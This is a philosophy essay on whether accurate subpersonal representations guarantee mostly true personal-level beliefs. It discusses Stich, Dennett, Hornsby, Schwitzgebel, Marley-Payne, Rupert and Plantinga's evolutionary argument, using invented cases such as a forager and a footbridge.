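# Subpersonal representation and personal-level belief: can a system map its surroundings reliably and still believe falsehoods?

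## The two levels and the ways they can disagree

Philosophers of psychology distinguish a person's beliefs from the subpersonal representations in her brain. A belief, such as Anna's belief that the bus leaves at nine, belongs to the whole person, while a subpersonal representation belongs to a part of her. For example, a state of Anna's visual system carries information about the height of the kerb, and other parts of her brain use it to place her foot. Nobody gets about for long without many accurate representations of this kind. Philosophers disagree about whether successful action also requires most of a person's beliefs to be true. A similar question arises for artificial neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, because the text they produce may contradict information carried by their internal states.

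Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, takes a simple example of the two levels from experiments by the vision scientist Béla Julesz. Julesz filled a grid of 100 by 100 cells with black and white dots at random, so that the pattern itself held no clue to depth. Viewers saw no depth when he presented identical copies to each eye, but when he shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section appeared in front of the rest or behind it, depending on whether he had moved it toward the nose or toward the ears.

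A viewer in this experiment reports, and presumably believes, that some of the dots look nearer than others, but she can't say why. Some mechanism in her visual system has measured binocular disparity, the difference between the places where matching dots fall on her two retinas. She is unaware of this measurement, but it led to her belief. The patterns are in fact flat, so a viewer who concluded from their appearance that some dots really were nearer would be wrong, even though the disparity measurement that led to her mistake was correct.

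### Two kinds of psychological explanation

The terms "personal" and "subpersonal" come from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who in *Content and Consciousness* (1969) distinguished the explanatory level of "people and their sensations and activities" from "the sub-personal level ...". Either level can be used to explain why the viewer said that the dots stood out. A personal-level answer cites her experience and wishes, namely that the dots looked nearer to her and that she wanted to give an honest report. A subpersonal answer describes her two retinas, the measurement of disparity and what her brain did with the result.

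Explanations that appeal to retinas and disparity are familiar now, but counting them as psychology was controversial in the 1960s. Drayson's *The personal/subpersonal distinction* describes how psychologists such as Deutsch and Attneave took a capacity of the whole person, like depth perception, and broke it into simpler capacities, which they assigned to subsystems. These included discriminating between inputs and evaluating information. Critics objected that a word like "evaluate" applies to people and not to their parts, much as "wet" applies to water and not to its atoms. They also suspected a regress, since an inner evaluator would need another evaluator inside it. As Drayson presents it, Dennett answered that some parts of the brain behave enough like people for psychological terms to apply to them. He also argued that the regress stops if each subsystem is made of less intelligent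 ones, down to parts so simple that nobody needs psychological terms to describe them.

The line between the personal and the subpersonal has been hard to draw exactly. Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, draws it by direction of explanation. Personal explanations account for an event by earlier events, as when we explain an action by a prior desire, while subpersonal explanations account for a capacity by its components. *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) offers a good counterexample in theories of how a hearer arrives at a representation of what a speaker meant. Such a theory describes a sequence of events, but every event occurs in a subsystem of the hearer, and it would be odd to deny that the theory is subpersonal.

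The same paper proposes to sort statements by their obvious subject matter instead. A statement is personal if anyone who understands it can see that it is about a person's mental events or intentional actions, and subpersonal if they can see that it is about the person's parts or internal organisation. "Paul believes that snow is white" is personal, and "Paul's visual module computes a sketch of his surroundings" is subpersonal. An advantage of this test is that it leaves open whether investigation will show Paul's belief to be one of the states inside him.

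### What marks a belief off from the states that cause it

Dennett's distinction is between kinds of explanation, but Stich wanted to classify psychological states. He called states "subdoxastic" (below belief) if they help to cause beliefs without being beliefs themselves, and he asked why it seems so obvious that the registration of disparity is one of them. He answered that beliefs ordinarily have two features that these states lack.

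One difference is that people have access to their beliefs. If an attentive and cooperative adult believes that something is so, and someone asks her about it in a language she understands, she will generally say that it is so. She can normally also say that she believes it, and when she turns her attention to the matter, she has a characteristic awareness of it. Stich claims only that this would happen if nothing interfered. That leaves room for the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis, which some mechanism is supposed to keep from a person who would otherwise have access to them. We know of no such mechanism in the case of disparity, yet the viewer is aware only of how near the dots look, not of the disparity itself.

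The other feature is inferential integration. Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because, given suitable further beliefs, almost any belief can help to produce almost any other. Suppose a belief and a state in the early visual system have the same content, that a dot on a certain part of the left retina lies five seconds of arc nearer the nose than its partner on the right retina. A person can acquire the belief from a trusted informant or an instrument reading, and can infer any number of things from it. But probably no belief can produce the visual state by inference, and that state leads directly only to beliefs about how near things look and perhaps a few other features of the scene.

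Grammar gives Stich his other main example. Show someone with no training in linguistics a few grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and she will sort new ones with impressive consistency, though she cannot say how. Suppose that her language system does this by means of stored rules, and call one of them *r*. Suppose too that she has come to believe that if *r* is a rule of her language then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule does not combine with her belief. A person who believed that *r* was a rule, even falsely, would be likely to draw the conclusion at once. (Stich himself doubted that speakers store grammatical rules in quite this form and used the assumption because it makes the contrast easy to see.)

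Access and integration are not always equally clear. In experiments by the psychologist E. H. Hess, men found a girl more attractive in a photograph that Hess had retouched to enlarge her pupils, but they generally could not name any difference between it and the original. Some might have noticed the pupils if asked about them, so the state that registered pupil size was not wholly inaccessible. Stich still declined to call it a belief, because a man who believed that the earlobes in the retouched picture were larger would not combine this with the registered pupil size and conclude that several features were larger. He could do so only after forming a conscious belief about the pupils. On this view, asking him about them would create a belief rather than uncover one. Stich admitted that intuition is weaker here than in his other cases, and he left open why access and integration usually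 go together.

Gilbert Harman had argued that retinal stimulations are beliefs, because perception involves inference all the way down to them and inference is a relation among beliefs. If he were right, the question of whether accurate tracking brings true belief would be much easier, because each accurate state in the visual system would already be a true belief, and a person would have an enormous number of them. Stich agreed that inference probably extends far below anything we would ordinarily call a belief, but he denied that only beliefs can enter into it. Harman's own difficulty in saying what the retinal "beliefs" are about supports Stich. A perceiver who knows nothing of retinas does not believe that her retina is being stimulated in a certain way, and no other candidate for the content is more plausible. Even if we called all these states beliefs, we would need a new word for the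 accessible and integrated ones, and we would still have to ask whether accurate tracking makes those true.

### What "subpersonal state" means

Drayson points out that Stich thought of beliefs themselves as states of a cognitive subsystem, one that is accessible and integrated, alongside the specialised subsystems in which subdoxastic states occur. On his picture, a subpersonal theory of the mind would include both beliefs and subdoxastic states. Dennett's distinction between "personal" and "subpersonal" is therefore different from Stich's distinction between "belief" and "subdoxastic state", though many philosophers write as if they were the same.

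The phrase "subpersonal state" therefore has two meanings. It can cover every state that a subpersonal theory mentions, including any that turn out to be beliefs, or only the states, such as those in early vision, that correspond to nothing in our everyday talk about people. Drayson points out that the philosopher José Bermúdez moves from one meaning to the other within two sentences. Jerry Fodor had proposed that to believe something is to stand in a computational relation to an internal representation. Bermúdez describes this as a theory of subpersonal architecture, which is true in the first sense of "subpersonal". He adds that subpersonal states are cut off from conscious evaluation and self-criticism, which is true only in the second. He then concludes that Fodor's theory cannot explain how people evaluate their own thinking, but this does not follow, because the theory includes states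 that correspond to beliefs.

Here "subpersonal representation" means any state of a part of the system that carries information about something and that other parts use. This definition alone does not settle whether a given representation is also a belief, and "subdoxastic" refers only to those that are not. Defining the term this widely affects what could count as a disagreement between the levels. If Fodor is right that a belief consists in a relation to an inner representation with the same content, then Anna's belief that the bus leaves at nine and the corresponding representation are true or false together. For her brain to represent the time correctly while she believes something false about it, there must be another state, with a different content, that guides some of what she does but does not make up her belief.

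### A rival reading

Other philosophers think Dennett's distinction is deeper than one between wholes and parts. John McDowell holds that when we explain people by their beliefs and desires, we show that what they think or do is roughly what it rationally ought to be. Descriptions of mechanisms include no such standard. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and sub-personal*, argues that this contrast was the point of Dennett's distinction and that he later abandoned it. She compares persons with gases. Kinetic theory explains the behaviour of a mass of gas by describing its molecules, but the descriptions of the gas and of the molecules are equally impersonal. In her view, nothing comparable will make a person intelligible, because once we turn to the nervous system "the person is out of the picture".

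For Hornsby, it follows that we must treat personal explanation as genuine explanation and must not expect facts about the brain to answer the questions that personal explanations answer. If you got on a bus because you thought it went to Westminster, a fuller account of your neurons would not improve on that explanation. It would help explain how creatures with brains like ours can read signs and form beliefs about buses, which Hornsby is happy to leave to psychology. McDowell makes the same point by distinguishing what enables a fact about a person from what constitutes it.

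Both readings may have a basis in Dennett. The 2026 conference abstract *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* places him on Hornsby's side about pain, since he wrote that when we turn to nerves and brains, we leave the subject of pain behind. It places him much closer to Fodor about reasons, since he wrote that what makes a reason the real reason for an action is that an information-processing event with the same content was among the action's causes. Other philosophers draw the line differently. Westfall, in *Constructing Persons*, counts a psychological state as personal when it corresponds to one of the kinds of everyday psychology.

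On Hornsby's reading, a scan that found a map of a city in someone's brain would not show what that person believed about the city, whether the map was accurate or not. But even if the brain only enables a person to have beliefs, one can still ask whether a brain that tracks its surroundings reliably and guides behaviour well could enable beliefs that are mostly false.

### Representation, content and indicators

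When we call a state a representation, we treat it as something that can be accurate or inaccurate. Its content is the condition that must hold for it to be accurate. The content of the state in the viewer's visual system is that a dot on her left retina lies a certain distance nearer her nose than its partner on the right. The state is accurate if the dot lies there, but if a fault in the system produces the same state when the two dots are level, it misrepresents them. Beliefs have content in the same sense, and a belief is false when its condition does not hold.

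There is no agreed account of what gives a brain state its content. Stich offers only a hint of a deflationary one. He suggests that to say a state represents something is to say that it resembles the corresponding belief in some interesting way, whether in its usual causes, the inferences it enters into or its other effects. Resemblance comes in degrees, and he sets no minimum, so how much a researcher should require depends on the purpose of the research. Anyone who accepts this view should expect some disputes about what an inner state "really" represents to have no single right answer.

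The philosopher Alvin Plantinga uses the word "indicator" for an internal structure that varies with the environment and steers behaviour, whether or not any belief is involved. The metal strip in an old thermostat does both, since it bends as the room cools and so switches on the heating. We can describe everything the strip does without mentioning truth. If it sticks, we can say that it no longer varies with the temperature without attributing a false belief to the thermostat. Some indicators in animals may also be representations, and some of those may be beliefs, but varying with the surroundings and producing useful movements is not enough to make them either.

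### Tracking reliability and the truth ratio

"Reliable" means different things for an indicator and for a body of beliefs. An internal state's tracking reliability is how dependably it varies with the condition it is used to respond to. A person's truth ratio is the share of her beliefs that are true, and this is what Plantinga means when he asks whether our faculties are reliable.

In an invented example, a forager comes across 1,000 mushrooms, 100 of them poisonous. A state of her brain switches on at 95 of the poisonous ones and, by mistake, at 45 of the 900 edible ones. Whenever it switches on, she leaves the mushroom alone. The state is therefore right about 950 of the 1,000 mushrooms, a tracking reliability of 95 per cent. We can now ask what she might believe if that state and her behaviour stayed the same.

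| What she believes | Beliefs formed | True | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; she just leaves the mushroom alone | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| "This one is poisonous", whenever the state is on | 140 | 95 | 68% |
| The same, and "this one is edible" whenever it is off | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| "A spirit guards this one", whenever the state is on | 140 | 0 | 0% |

The forager eats the same mushrooms in every row. Her truth ratio equals her tracking reliability only in the row where she forms a belief on every occasion and its content matches the condition that the state tracks. Without the beliefs about edible mushrooms, the ratio falls to 68 per cent, even though the state and what she believes when it is on are unchanged. It falls because most of the mushrooms were edible, so her true beliefs about them had made up most of the total. The row about spirits changes only the content of the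 beliefs, not their timing.

A forager like the one in the last row may not be possible. The table stipulates that her beliefs are about spirits, but many philosophers would deny that we can so freely assign contents to states that track poison so well. The truth ratio for her beliefs about mushrooms also does not settle the ratio for all her beliefs. That would require some way of counting beliefs, and it is not obvious how many beliefs a person has about a single mushroom. The arithmetic shows only that the two quantities are distinct. An argument from a high value of one to a high value of the other therefore needs a further premise about how beliefs get their contents or how tracking produces beliefs.

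Several such premises have defenders. They are meant to support tight coupling, the thesis that reliable subpersonal tracking makes mostly true belief necessary or very likely. Someone who denies this thesis must hold that a system could track its surroundings reliably at the subpersonal level and still have largely false beliefs. Here it helps to distinguish three situations that are easily confused.

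### Three ways of coming apart

A part of the system can track something the person has no beliefs about. The visual system tracks binocular disparity, for example, but almost no one has beliefs about it. The same goes for the rules of grammar, if speakers store them. The two levels don't conflict in these cases, because a viewer who has no belief about the positions of dots on her retinas isn't wrong about them. Nor does the missing belief change her ratio of true to false beliefs.

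*Tracking with a contrary belief.* A part of the system represents something correctly, but the person believes the opposite. Stich's discussion of grammar suggests an example. A linguist might believe, on theoretical grounds, that no rule of a certain type has a certain characteristic. Yet her own language system contains a rule of that type which does have it, and she uses the rule correctly in every conversation. Because the stored rule does not enter into her reasoning, it gives her no reason to give up the theory, and she could go on using the rule correctly and believing the theory for the rest of her life.

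One level can be accurate and the other inaccurate without the two contradicting each other. The viewer who believes that some of Julesz's dots are really nearer has a false belief, while her visual system measures disparity accurately. But the belief is about distance in the world and the measurement is about positions on the retina, and both would be accurate if she were looking at a real object in relief. To show that the two levels contradict each other, an investigator has to establish what each represents and find that both could not be accurate together.

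In *tracking with mostly false beliefs*, a person's subpersonal systems track what they need to track and her behaviour succeeds, but most of her beliefs are false, about ordinary matters as well as obscure ones. The forager in the last row would come close to this if she also tracked rivers, neighbours and the weather successfully while holding false beliefs about them, as she does with mushrooms. Tight coupling rules this situation out, or at least makes it very unlikely.

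Combining examples of the other two situations does not produce an example of this one. Brain states about which a person has no beliefs do not change her truth ratio, however many there are. Contrary beliefs do lower it, but each counts as only one false belief. If the forager has 10,000 other beliefs, 9,000 of them true, her 140 false beliefs about spirits lower the ratio from 90 per cent to just under 89. A defender of tight coupling can accept all these examples, because the thesis allows for error and denies only that false beliefs could predominate.

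An experimenter who shows that a person is wrong about one thing usually relies on her being right about many others. The viewer of the dots has to see that there is a pattern in front of her, understand the question and know which region she is describing, or the experimenter could learn nothing about depth from her answer. Because finding an error this way depends on many true beliefs, even a long list of such errors is weak evidence that most beliefs could be false. This does not prove that they could not be, and the errors do count against one simple argument for tight coupling, that a belief must be true if the states that produced it were accurate. But to make widespread error credible, someone would have to explain why whatever turns tracking into belief would go wrong on most matters at once without disrupting behaviour.

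## What makes a state a belief of the whole system

Whether most of a person's beliefs are true depends partly on which of her states count as beliefs. Stich's criteria of access and integration settle clear cases such as binocular disparity, but philosophers still disagree about what a belief is. On one common account, a belief is a representation that the mind stores and uses in a certain way. On another, it is whatever the best interpretation of a person's behaviour ascribes to her. A third identifies it with a pattern in what she tends to do, think and feel, and a fourth with what she sincerely avows.

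An invented case shows how the accounts differ. Marta's shortest way to work crosses an old footbridge. A neighbour has told her that the council repaired it, and she sincerely tells anyone who asks that it is safe. Crossing would save her ten minutes, which she would like, but she always walks round by the road instead. The neighbour was wrong, because one of the beams has rotted and the deck sags a little. Some state of Marta's brain registers the sag and steers her away without her being aware of it, and the same state lets her cross sound bridges without hesitation. An accurate state therefore guides her walking even though what she says about the bridge is false.

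### A stored representation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the core of the stored-representation account. On this account, believing that the bridge is safe means having a representation with that content that plays the right role. The representation must be available for relevant inferences and for working out how to get what one wants. In Fodor's version, it is a sentence in an inner "language of thought".

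Marta believes that the bridge is safe, because she stored what her neighbour told her and reasons with it. She would conclude, for example, that a friend with a pram could cross. Whether she also believes that the bridge is unsafe depends on what else the state that registers the sag can influence. If it only steers her away from the bridge as she walks, it is subdoxastic, and she has a false belief alongside an accurate state. If it also leads her to set her alarm earlier and to look up buses when her ankle hurts, it begins to look like a second belief, and she would have both a true and a false belief about the bridge.

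If the representations are like sentences, two contradictory ones can remain stored until an inference brings them together. Some philosophers think they are more like maps. This would explain why changing one belief seems to change many others without effort, since moving a mountain on a map also changes its distance from everything else. But it is hard to see how a single map could show the bridge as both safe and unsafe, so Marta would need two maps and some way of relating them.

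Fred Dretske's account requires more for belief than for representation. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that align with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, these guide the bacteria down, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. Dretske would say that the magnets represent the direction of safer water because their function is to indicate it. On his account, the bacteria have no beliefs, because belief requires an integrated set of such systems, acquired partly through associative learning and ready to guide behaviour. If Marta's response to sagging decks came from experience and worked together with many similar states, it might count as a belief. Dretske thought that the exact amount of structure required was a matter of terminology. If so, whether Marta has one belief about the bridge or two may also be a matter of terminology.

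### The best interpretation

Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it will act rationally. When Heddy boards up her windows and stocks up on provisions, ascribing to her the belief that a hurricane may be coming lets us see a pattern that we would miss if we described her only as a physical body. For Dennett, having beliefs consists in showing such patterns. He accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have beliefs too.

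Interpreting Marta is harder. An interpreter can predict her route by assuming she believes the bridge is unsafe, but can predict her answers by assuming she believes it is safe. The interpreter could say that she believes it is safe but has an unexplained aversion to it, or that she believes it is unsafe but is deceived about her own opinion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both Dennett and Davidson accept that incompatible interpretations can sometimes do equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. Marta has a false belief about the bridge only if the first interpretation is better.

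Davidson gives more weight to language. He imagines an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has to work out what her words mean and what she believes at the same time, by observing her in her surroundings. Such an interpreter might at first wonder whether Marta's word "safe" means "dangerous", but would drop this idea on hearing her use it of the bridges she does cross. (Davidson also argued that no interpreter could find a speaker wrong about most things, which would rule out widespread error however we describe Marta.)

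### Dispositions and in-between belief

Suppose a visitor from space settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if we have no idea what is inside his head. Dispositional accounts of belief build on this reaction. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2002) proposes that to believe something is to match, closely enough and in the right respects, the cluster of dispositions people associate with that belief. Someone who believes there is beer in her fridge will tend to say so, go to the fridge when she wants one, feel surprised if she finds none, and infer that there is beer in the house. None of these dispositions is necessary or sufficient on its own. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made a similar point in 1949. Someone who believes the ice is dangerously thin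 says so and draws conclusions from it, but she also skates warily and shudders.

A person can fail to show some of these dispositions and still have the belief. A man who is stingy with his beer may not tell guests about it, but this does not count against his believing that it is there. Marta has no such excuse, because she wants to save the ten minutes. Her speech and reasoning fit the belief that the bridge is safe, but the way she walks does not. Schwitzgebel would say she is somewhere between believing it and not believing it.

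Schwitzgebel gives the example of Ellen, who studied Spanish for four years and will readily agree that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. The rule is false, and she correctly uses words such as "anarquista" as masculine when she is talking about a man. We can say that she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate about Spanish, but not if we want to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in conversation. In another of his examples, Geraldine sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana, but she is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he does. Each woman is confident of one thing in some situations and of the opposite in others, which is different from being unsure, as she might be about the toss of a coin. Schwitzgebel holds that once we have described all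 these dispositions, there is no further fact about what Ellen or Geraldine really believes.

On this account, a system can hold a plainly false belief alongside an accurate state if that state governs only a narrow skill. A driver may know exactly how far to turn the wheel to enter her driveway without being able to say how far. If she consistently gave the wrong angle when asked, we might reasonably say that she believed her answer. But the more of her behavior the accurate state controls, the less she resembles someone who believes the opposite.

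Schwitzgebel's account therefore gives tight coupling some support, but only against false beliefs that would lead a person to behave differently. The forager who thinks that a spirit guards each poisonous mushroom leaves those mushrooms alone, as someone with that belief would, so her avoidance gives no reason to deny that she has it.

### Speech or action

On the avowal account, Marta believes that the bridge is safe. The state that keeps her off it is accurate, but it is not one of her beliefs. This account most easily allows someone to act successfully while holding a false belief, because nothing she does counts against what she sincerely says. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne calls this account "intellectualism" and includes conscious judgement as well as speech.

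He argues that we cannot hold both that people will sincerely say whatever they believe and that every state with the appropriate role in guiding action is a belief. In one of his examples, a visitor to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon says she is in no danger but trembles and sweats as she crosses. In another, Ben has heard that the bridge on his way to work is closed and says he will have to go round, but then sets off along the old route. Ben's case is the reverse of Marta's, since his statement is accurate and the state that guides his driving is not.

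Intellectualists need a reason to prefer speech. Reflexes also guide behaviour, so belief presumably requires some sophistication, and perhaps only the states behind speech and conscious judgement have enough. The philosopher Tamar Gendler argues that beliefs change as soon as the evidence does. The visitor would stop calling the walkway safe if she learned that the glass was weak, but she keeps trembling whatever the staff tell her.

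Marley-Payne replies that what we say often fails this test. A student may read a sound proof several times before he accepts that there are different sizes of infinity. Someone who defends eating meat may be unmoved by any description of a slaughterhouse and change his mind only when he visits one. Unspoken states can also respond to evidence. A baseball fielder runs to where the ball will land because he can see its path, though he cannot say where it will land. The visitor, too, might stop trembling if she jumped up and down and felt the glass hold. Marley-Payne also cites an experiment by Halberstadt and Levine (1999), in which basketball experts who first had to give and analyse their reasons predicted the result of a game less accurately than those who did not.

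Marley-Payne makes the same argument about Stich's other mark of belief, integration. When asked for a four-letter English word ending in E-N-Y, many people can't think of one, though they can spell "deny" at once. The knowledge they can put into words is therefore less integrated than it seems. Ben's unspoken state affects more than his steering. It also leads him to bring his dry cleaning, because the old route passes the cleaner's. Marley-Payne holds that a state need only be integrated with enough others to be a belief, and that both spoken and unspoken states can meet this standard.

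His examples show that speech fails a strict test, but they don't show that speech and action do equally well on a looser one. Schwitzgebel, who agrees with his conclusion, concedes in a commentary that intellectualists could still argue that what we say is substantially more responsive to evidence than what we do. In another commentary, Keith Frankish suggests that both sorts of state are beliefs but belong to separate reasoning systems, which is why contradictions between them can last. Marley-Payne doubts that two systems are enough and prefers to say people believe things relative to tasks. Relative to the task of advising others, Marta would believe that the bridge is safe, but relative to the task of walking to work, she would believe that it is unsafe.

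Schwitzgebel's main reason for a broad notion of belief is practical. He thinks that how we live matters more than what we endorse, and that we should reserve a word as important as "belief" for what matters more. This is partly a decision about how to use the word, and it affects what share of a system's beliefs are true. If we count accurate states that guide action as true beliefs, a system that tracks its surroundings well gains many of them without any change in what it says. But this does not make the beliefs it avows true, and some of those may have no effect on what it does. A reader of Marley-Payne's paper gave the example of two people who disagree about whether ordinary causes really produce their effects but otherwise behave identically. Marley-Payne replied that he also counts the states underlying speech as beliefs.

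### Unconscious beliefs and the denial of a personal level

Psychologists study "implicit attitudes", which influence behaviour without the person's awareness. An employer may sincerely say he believes in racial equality and still mark down applicants whose names he associates with black people. The philosopher Jack Lyons holds that such attitudes belong to the person even though they are unconscious. Westfall notes that Lyons also argues that a person's own beliefs can be part of her evidence, while subpersonal ones cannot. If the state that keeps Marta off the bridge is an unconscious belief of hers, then on Lyons's view she may have evidence against what she says. If it is merely subpersonal, she may be reasonable to trust her neighbour.

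Rupert, in *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, finds Lyons's position puzzling because implicit attitudes fail most of the usual tests for belonging to the person. People cannot introspect these attitudes or intentionally control their effects, and the resulting behaviour is not best explained as something they did for a reason. Rupert's broader objection is that there is no personal level, in the sense of a separate domain that philosophers can investigate by reflection or common sense while setting aside what science finds out about the brain.

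Rupert argues that cognitive science explains behaviour without any such division. He cites two experiments by Marco Perugini (2005), one on smoking and one on snacks. Perugini measured participants' explicit attitudes with methods such as questionnaires, and their implicit attitudes with methods such as a timed association test. He then compared statistical models of how these attitudes affected deliberate and spontaneous behaviour. In the best model for snacks, explicit attitudes affected deliberate behaviour and implicit attitudes affected spontaneous behaviour. In the best model for smoking, the effect of a person's implicit attitude on whether she smoked depended on her explicit attitude. Neither model places the attitudes at different levels. Rupert argues that even the separation found for snacks is not evidence of levels, since the effects of sight and hearing can also be separated.

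Perugini's two experiments illustrate Rupert's point that states can differ in what they cause without belonging to different levels. Rupert considers Perugini's approach typical, but two experiments cannot show what all of cognitive science needs. He expects that the best models of behaviour may well include beliefs, alongside states that nobody would ordinarily call beliefs, and he does not conclude that beliefs are unreal.

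Westfall's account suggests a reply. Persons have pains, skills and character traits as well as beliefs, and no single feature, such as consciousness or a particular causal role, seems to unite them all, so Westfall lets everyday psychology determine which states are personal. He compares personal states to money. A piece of metal is a dime because of how the mint produced it and because people accept rules under which that process makes dimes. Dimes are real even though chemists don't need the category. Similarly, the category of personal states could be real even if cognitive science doesn't recognize it, though it depends on how people understand one another's minds rather than on agreed rules.

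Rupert's answer to proposals of this sort is that a category in common use must also help explain something. People once distinguished witches from other women fairly consistently, by their appearance and habits, but there were no witches, because nobody had the powers that the word implied. Belief meets this requirement better than witchcraft does, since we successfully predict what people will do by ascribing beliefs to them, and Rupert allows that beliefs may be among the causes of behaviour. Westfall can therefore keep a distinction between what belongs to the person and what does not. But his account gives no reason to think that philosophers can study the personal side without help from science, which is the claim that Rupert most wants to reject.

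If Rupert is right, we can no longer ask what Marta believes at a personal level separate from the states that produce her behaviour, but we can still ask about those states. Some control what she says and others control where she walks, and he accepts that this is a real difference in their causal powers. The states behind a person's statements and reasoning might be mostly false while those that guide her movements are accurate. Whether this is possible depends on how the two sets of states are connected, and facts about her brain would then be direct evidence about it. In Marta's case, an investigator would look for what stops the state that registers the sag from changing what she says about the bridge.

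## Plantinga's argument that survival needs indicators but not true beliefs

Alvin Plantinga has argued since the early 1990s that accurate control of behaviour gives us no reason to expect mostly true beliefs. He aims to show that nobody can rationally accept both evolution and naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God, because anyone who accepted both would have reason to distrust all her beliefs, including those two. One premise of his argument, which bears directly on tight coupling, is that our cognitive faculties are unlikely to be reliable if naturalism and evolution are both true.

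Reliability again depends on the truth ratio. Plantinga explains in *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism* (2000) that he means an objective probability, not anyone's degree of confidence. He asks us to consider an imagined population instead of ourselves. We know that unguided evolution produced its members and that they have beliefs, but we may not assume that their beliefs are true. Because he thinks that nearly all naturalists are materialists, he supposes that each belief is a physical structure in the brain.

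### The frog and the bather

Plantinga defended this premise against the philosopher Paul Draper in a reply that Internet Infidels published as *Against “Sensible” Naturalism* (2007). Draper held that the long survival of our species is strong evidence that our faculties are reliable, because false beliefs would lead to harmful behaviour. Plantinga answered with an argument that has four steps:

1. Natural selection preserves creatures that behave in ways that help them to survive and reproduce.
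2. To behave in these ways, a creature needs indicators that track such things as food, mates and predators, and that connect in the right way with its muscles.
3. A creature can have an indicator of something and no belief about it, or a belief that contradicts what the indicator registers.
4. The survival of a species is therefore good evidence that its members have working indicators, but it is not evidence that most of their beliefs are true.

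A frog catching a fly illustrates the second step. Structures in the frog receive signals from its sense organs, vary with the fly's path, and connect with its muscles so that its tongue flicks out to catch it. The frog doesn't need beliefs to do this, whether or not it has any. The human body also has indicators of blood pressure, temperature and salt content, which work even though the person usually has no beliefs about these.

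For the third step, Plantinga imagines a man in a bathtub with an alligator. The man believes that the alligator is a mermaid, or even that he is sitting under a tree eating mangoes. His indicators still register the alligator, his muscles contract, and he leaps out of the tub. In earlier versions of the argument, Plantinga described a man whose false beliefs and strange desires happen to combine to make him flee a tiger, but the bather's beliefs need not give him any sensible reason to leap.

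If such cases are typical, Draper's evidence no longer supports reliability. Survival supports reliability only if creatures with reliable faculties are more likely to survive than creatures with unreliable ones, and Plantinga thinks the two are about equally likely to survive. But he has only stipulated what the bather believes. He still has to explain why a brain that responds so well to alligators might produce a belief about mangoes.

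### How a useful state could have a false content

A neural structure that is a belief has a content as well as neurophysiological properties, such as the number of its neurons and how fast they fire. Draper's naturalist holds that these properties cause the structure to have its content. Plantinga imagines the first creature to have a belief as an early member of the worm species *C. elegans*. Some neural structure in the worm has a neurophysiological property P, which helps cause useful behaviour. By a causal law, P also gives the structure its content, the proposition Q.

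Selection preserves P because of the behaviour, and Q comes with P. According to Plantinga, nothing in this process makes Q likely to be true, or even likely to be about the worm's surroundings. He compares Q to his belief, in a dream, that he is climbing a rock face in Yosemite. The brain state that produces this belief may well be useful to him, but the belief is false. He then extends the point to all later beliefs and species, including creatures like us.

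The forager who believes that a spirit guards each poisonous mushroom fits this description. Suppose her descendants inherit an improved version of the state that tracks poison, which no longer switches on at edible mushrooms. They will eat better than she did, but all their beliefs about spirits will still be false. Selection has made the indicator more accurate without improving the truth ratio.

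Plantinga's 2011 book *Where the Conflict Really Lies* applies this to beliefs that are themselves indicators. Cross's *On Plantinga on Belief in Naturalism* illustrates the idea with an extreme case, in which a state's content is the opposite of what it indicates. For example, a creature might have a state that occurs only when a predator is near and that makes it hide. If the state's content is that no predator is near, the creature's belief is always false, but it still escapes every time. The belief would be true only if the state occurred when no predator was near.

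Cross thinks Plantinga relies on an assumption he never quite states, that any assignment of contents to neural states is as probable as any other. Plantinga accepts that laws or identities settle which content each state has. He claims only that someone who knew a creature was material and well adapted would have no reason to expect these laws to favour true contents.

Plantinga concedes that true beliefs are useful. A gazelle that took lions for friendly, overgrown house cats would soon be dead. But he won't let naturalists appeal to this, because he is asking what they could expect from materialism and evolution alone. That restriction makes sense in an argument about whether naturalists may trust their own beliefs, but someone who only wants to know whether accurate tracking brings true belief can also use what she knows about real animals.

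### Causing behaviour by content and by truth

Plantinga has also defended a stronger claim, semantic epiphenomenalism, which holds that the content of a belief has no effect on behaviour. "Content and Natural Selection" (2011; translated into Turkish by Tugay Taşçı as *Naturalizme Karşı Evrimsel Argüman II*, 2023) begins with this claim. If a belief had the same neurophysiological properties but different content, it would seemingly have the same effect on nerves and muscles. A materialist should then think that content probably has no effect on behaviour, in which case selection could not favour true contents over false ones.

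To show how this would affect the overall probability that our faculties are reliable, Plantinga supposes a 0.9 probability that content has no effect, and a 0.2 probability that our faculties would be reliable in that case. Even if they were certain to be reliable otherwise, the overall probability would be 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.28. He says it would be ridiculous to take the exact figures seriously. *Naturalism Defeated*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book of essays on the argument, says this claim about content "appears to be the crucial reason" for the low probability.

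Plantinga's argument does not depend on semantic epiphenomenalism, the view that the content of a belief has no effect on behavior. Some materialists hold that having a certain content is the same as having a certain neurophysiological property. On their view, a belief could not keep the property and change its content, so there is no reason to think that the content has no effect. Plantinga accepts that these materialists avoid semantic epiphenomenalism, but he argues in the same article that selection for more useful beliefs would still not normally be selection for more reliable ways of forming beliefs.

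In his reply to Draper, Plantinga grants from the start that beliefs cause behaviour by virtue of their content, which he takes to mean that a belief would not have caused the behaviour if it had lacked that content. The bather's belief can meet this condition and still be false. So can the belief of a woman who runs to the station because she thinks her train leaves at nine. She would have walked if she had believed it left at ten, so what she believes affects what she does. But she would run just as fast if the timetable had changed and her belief were false.

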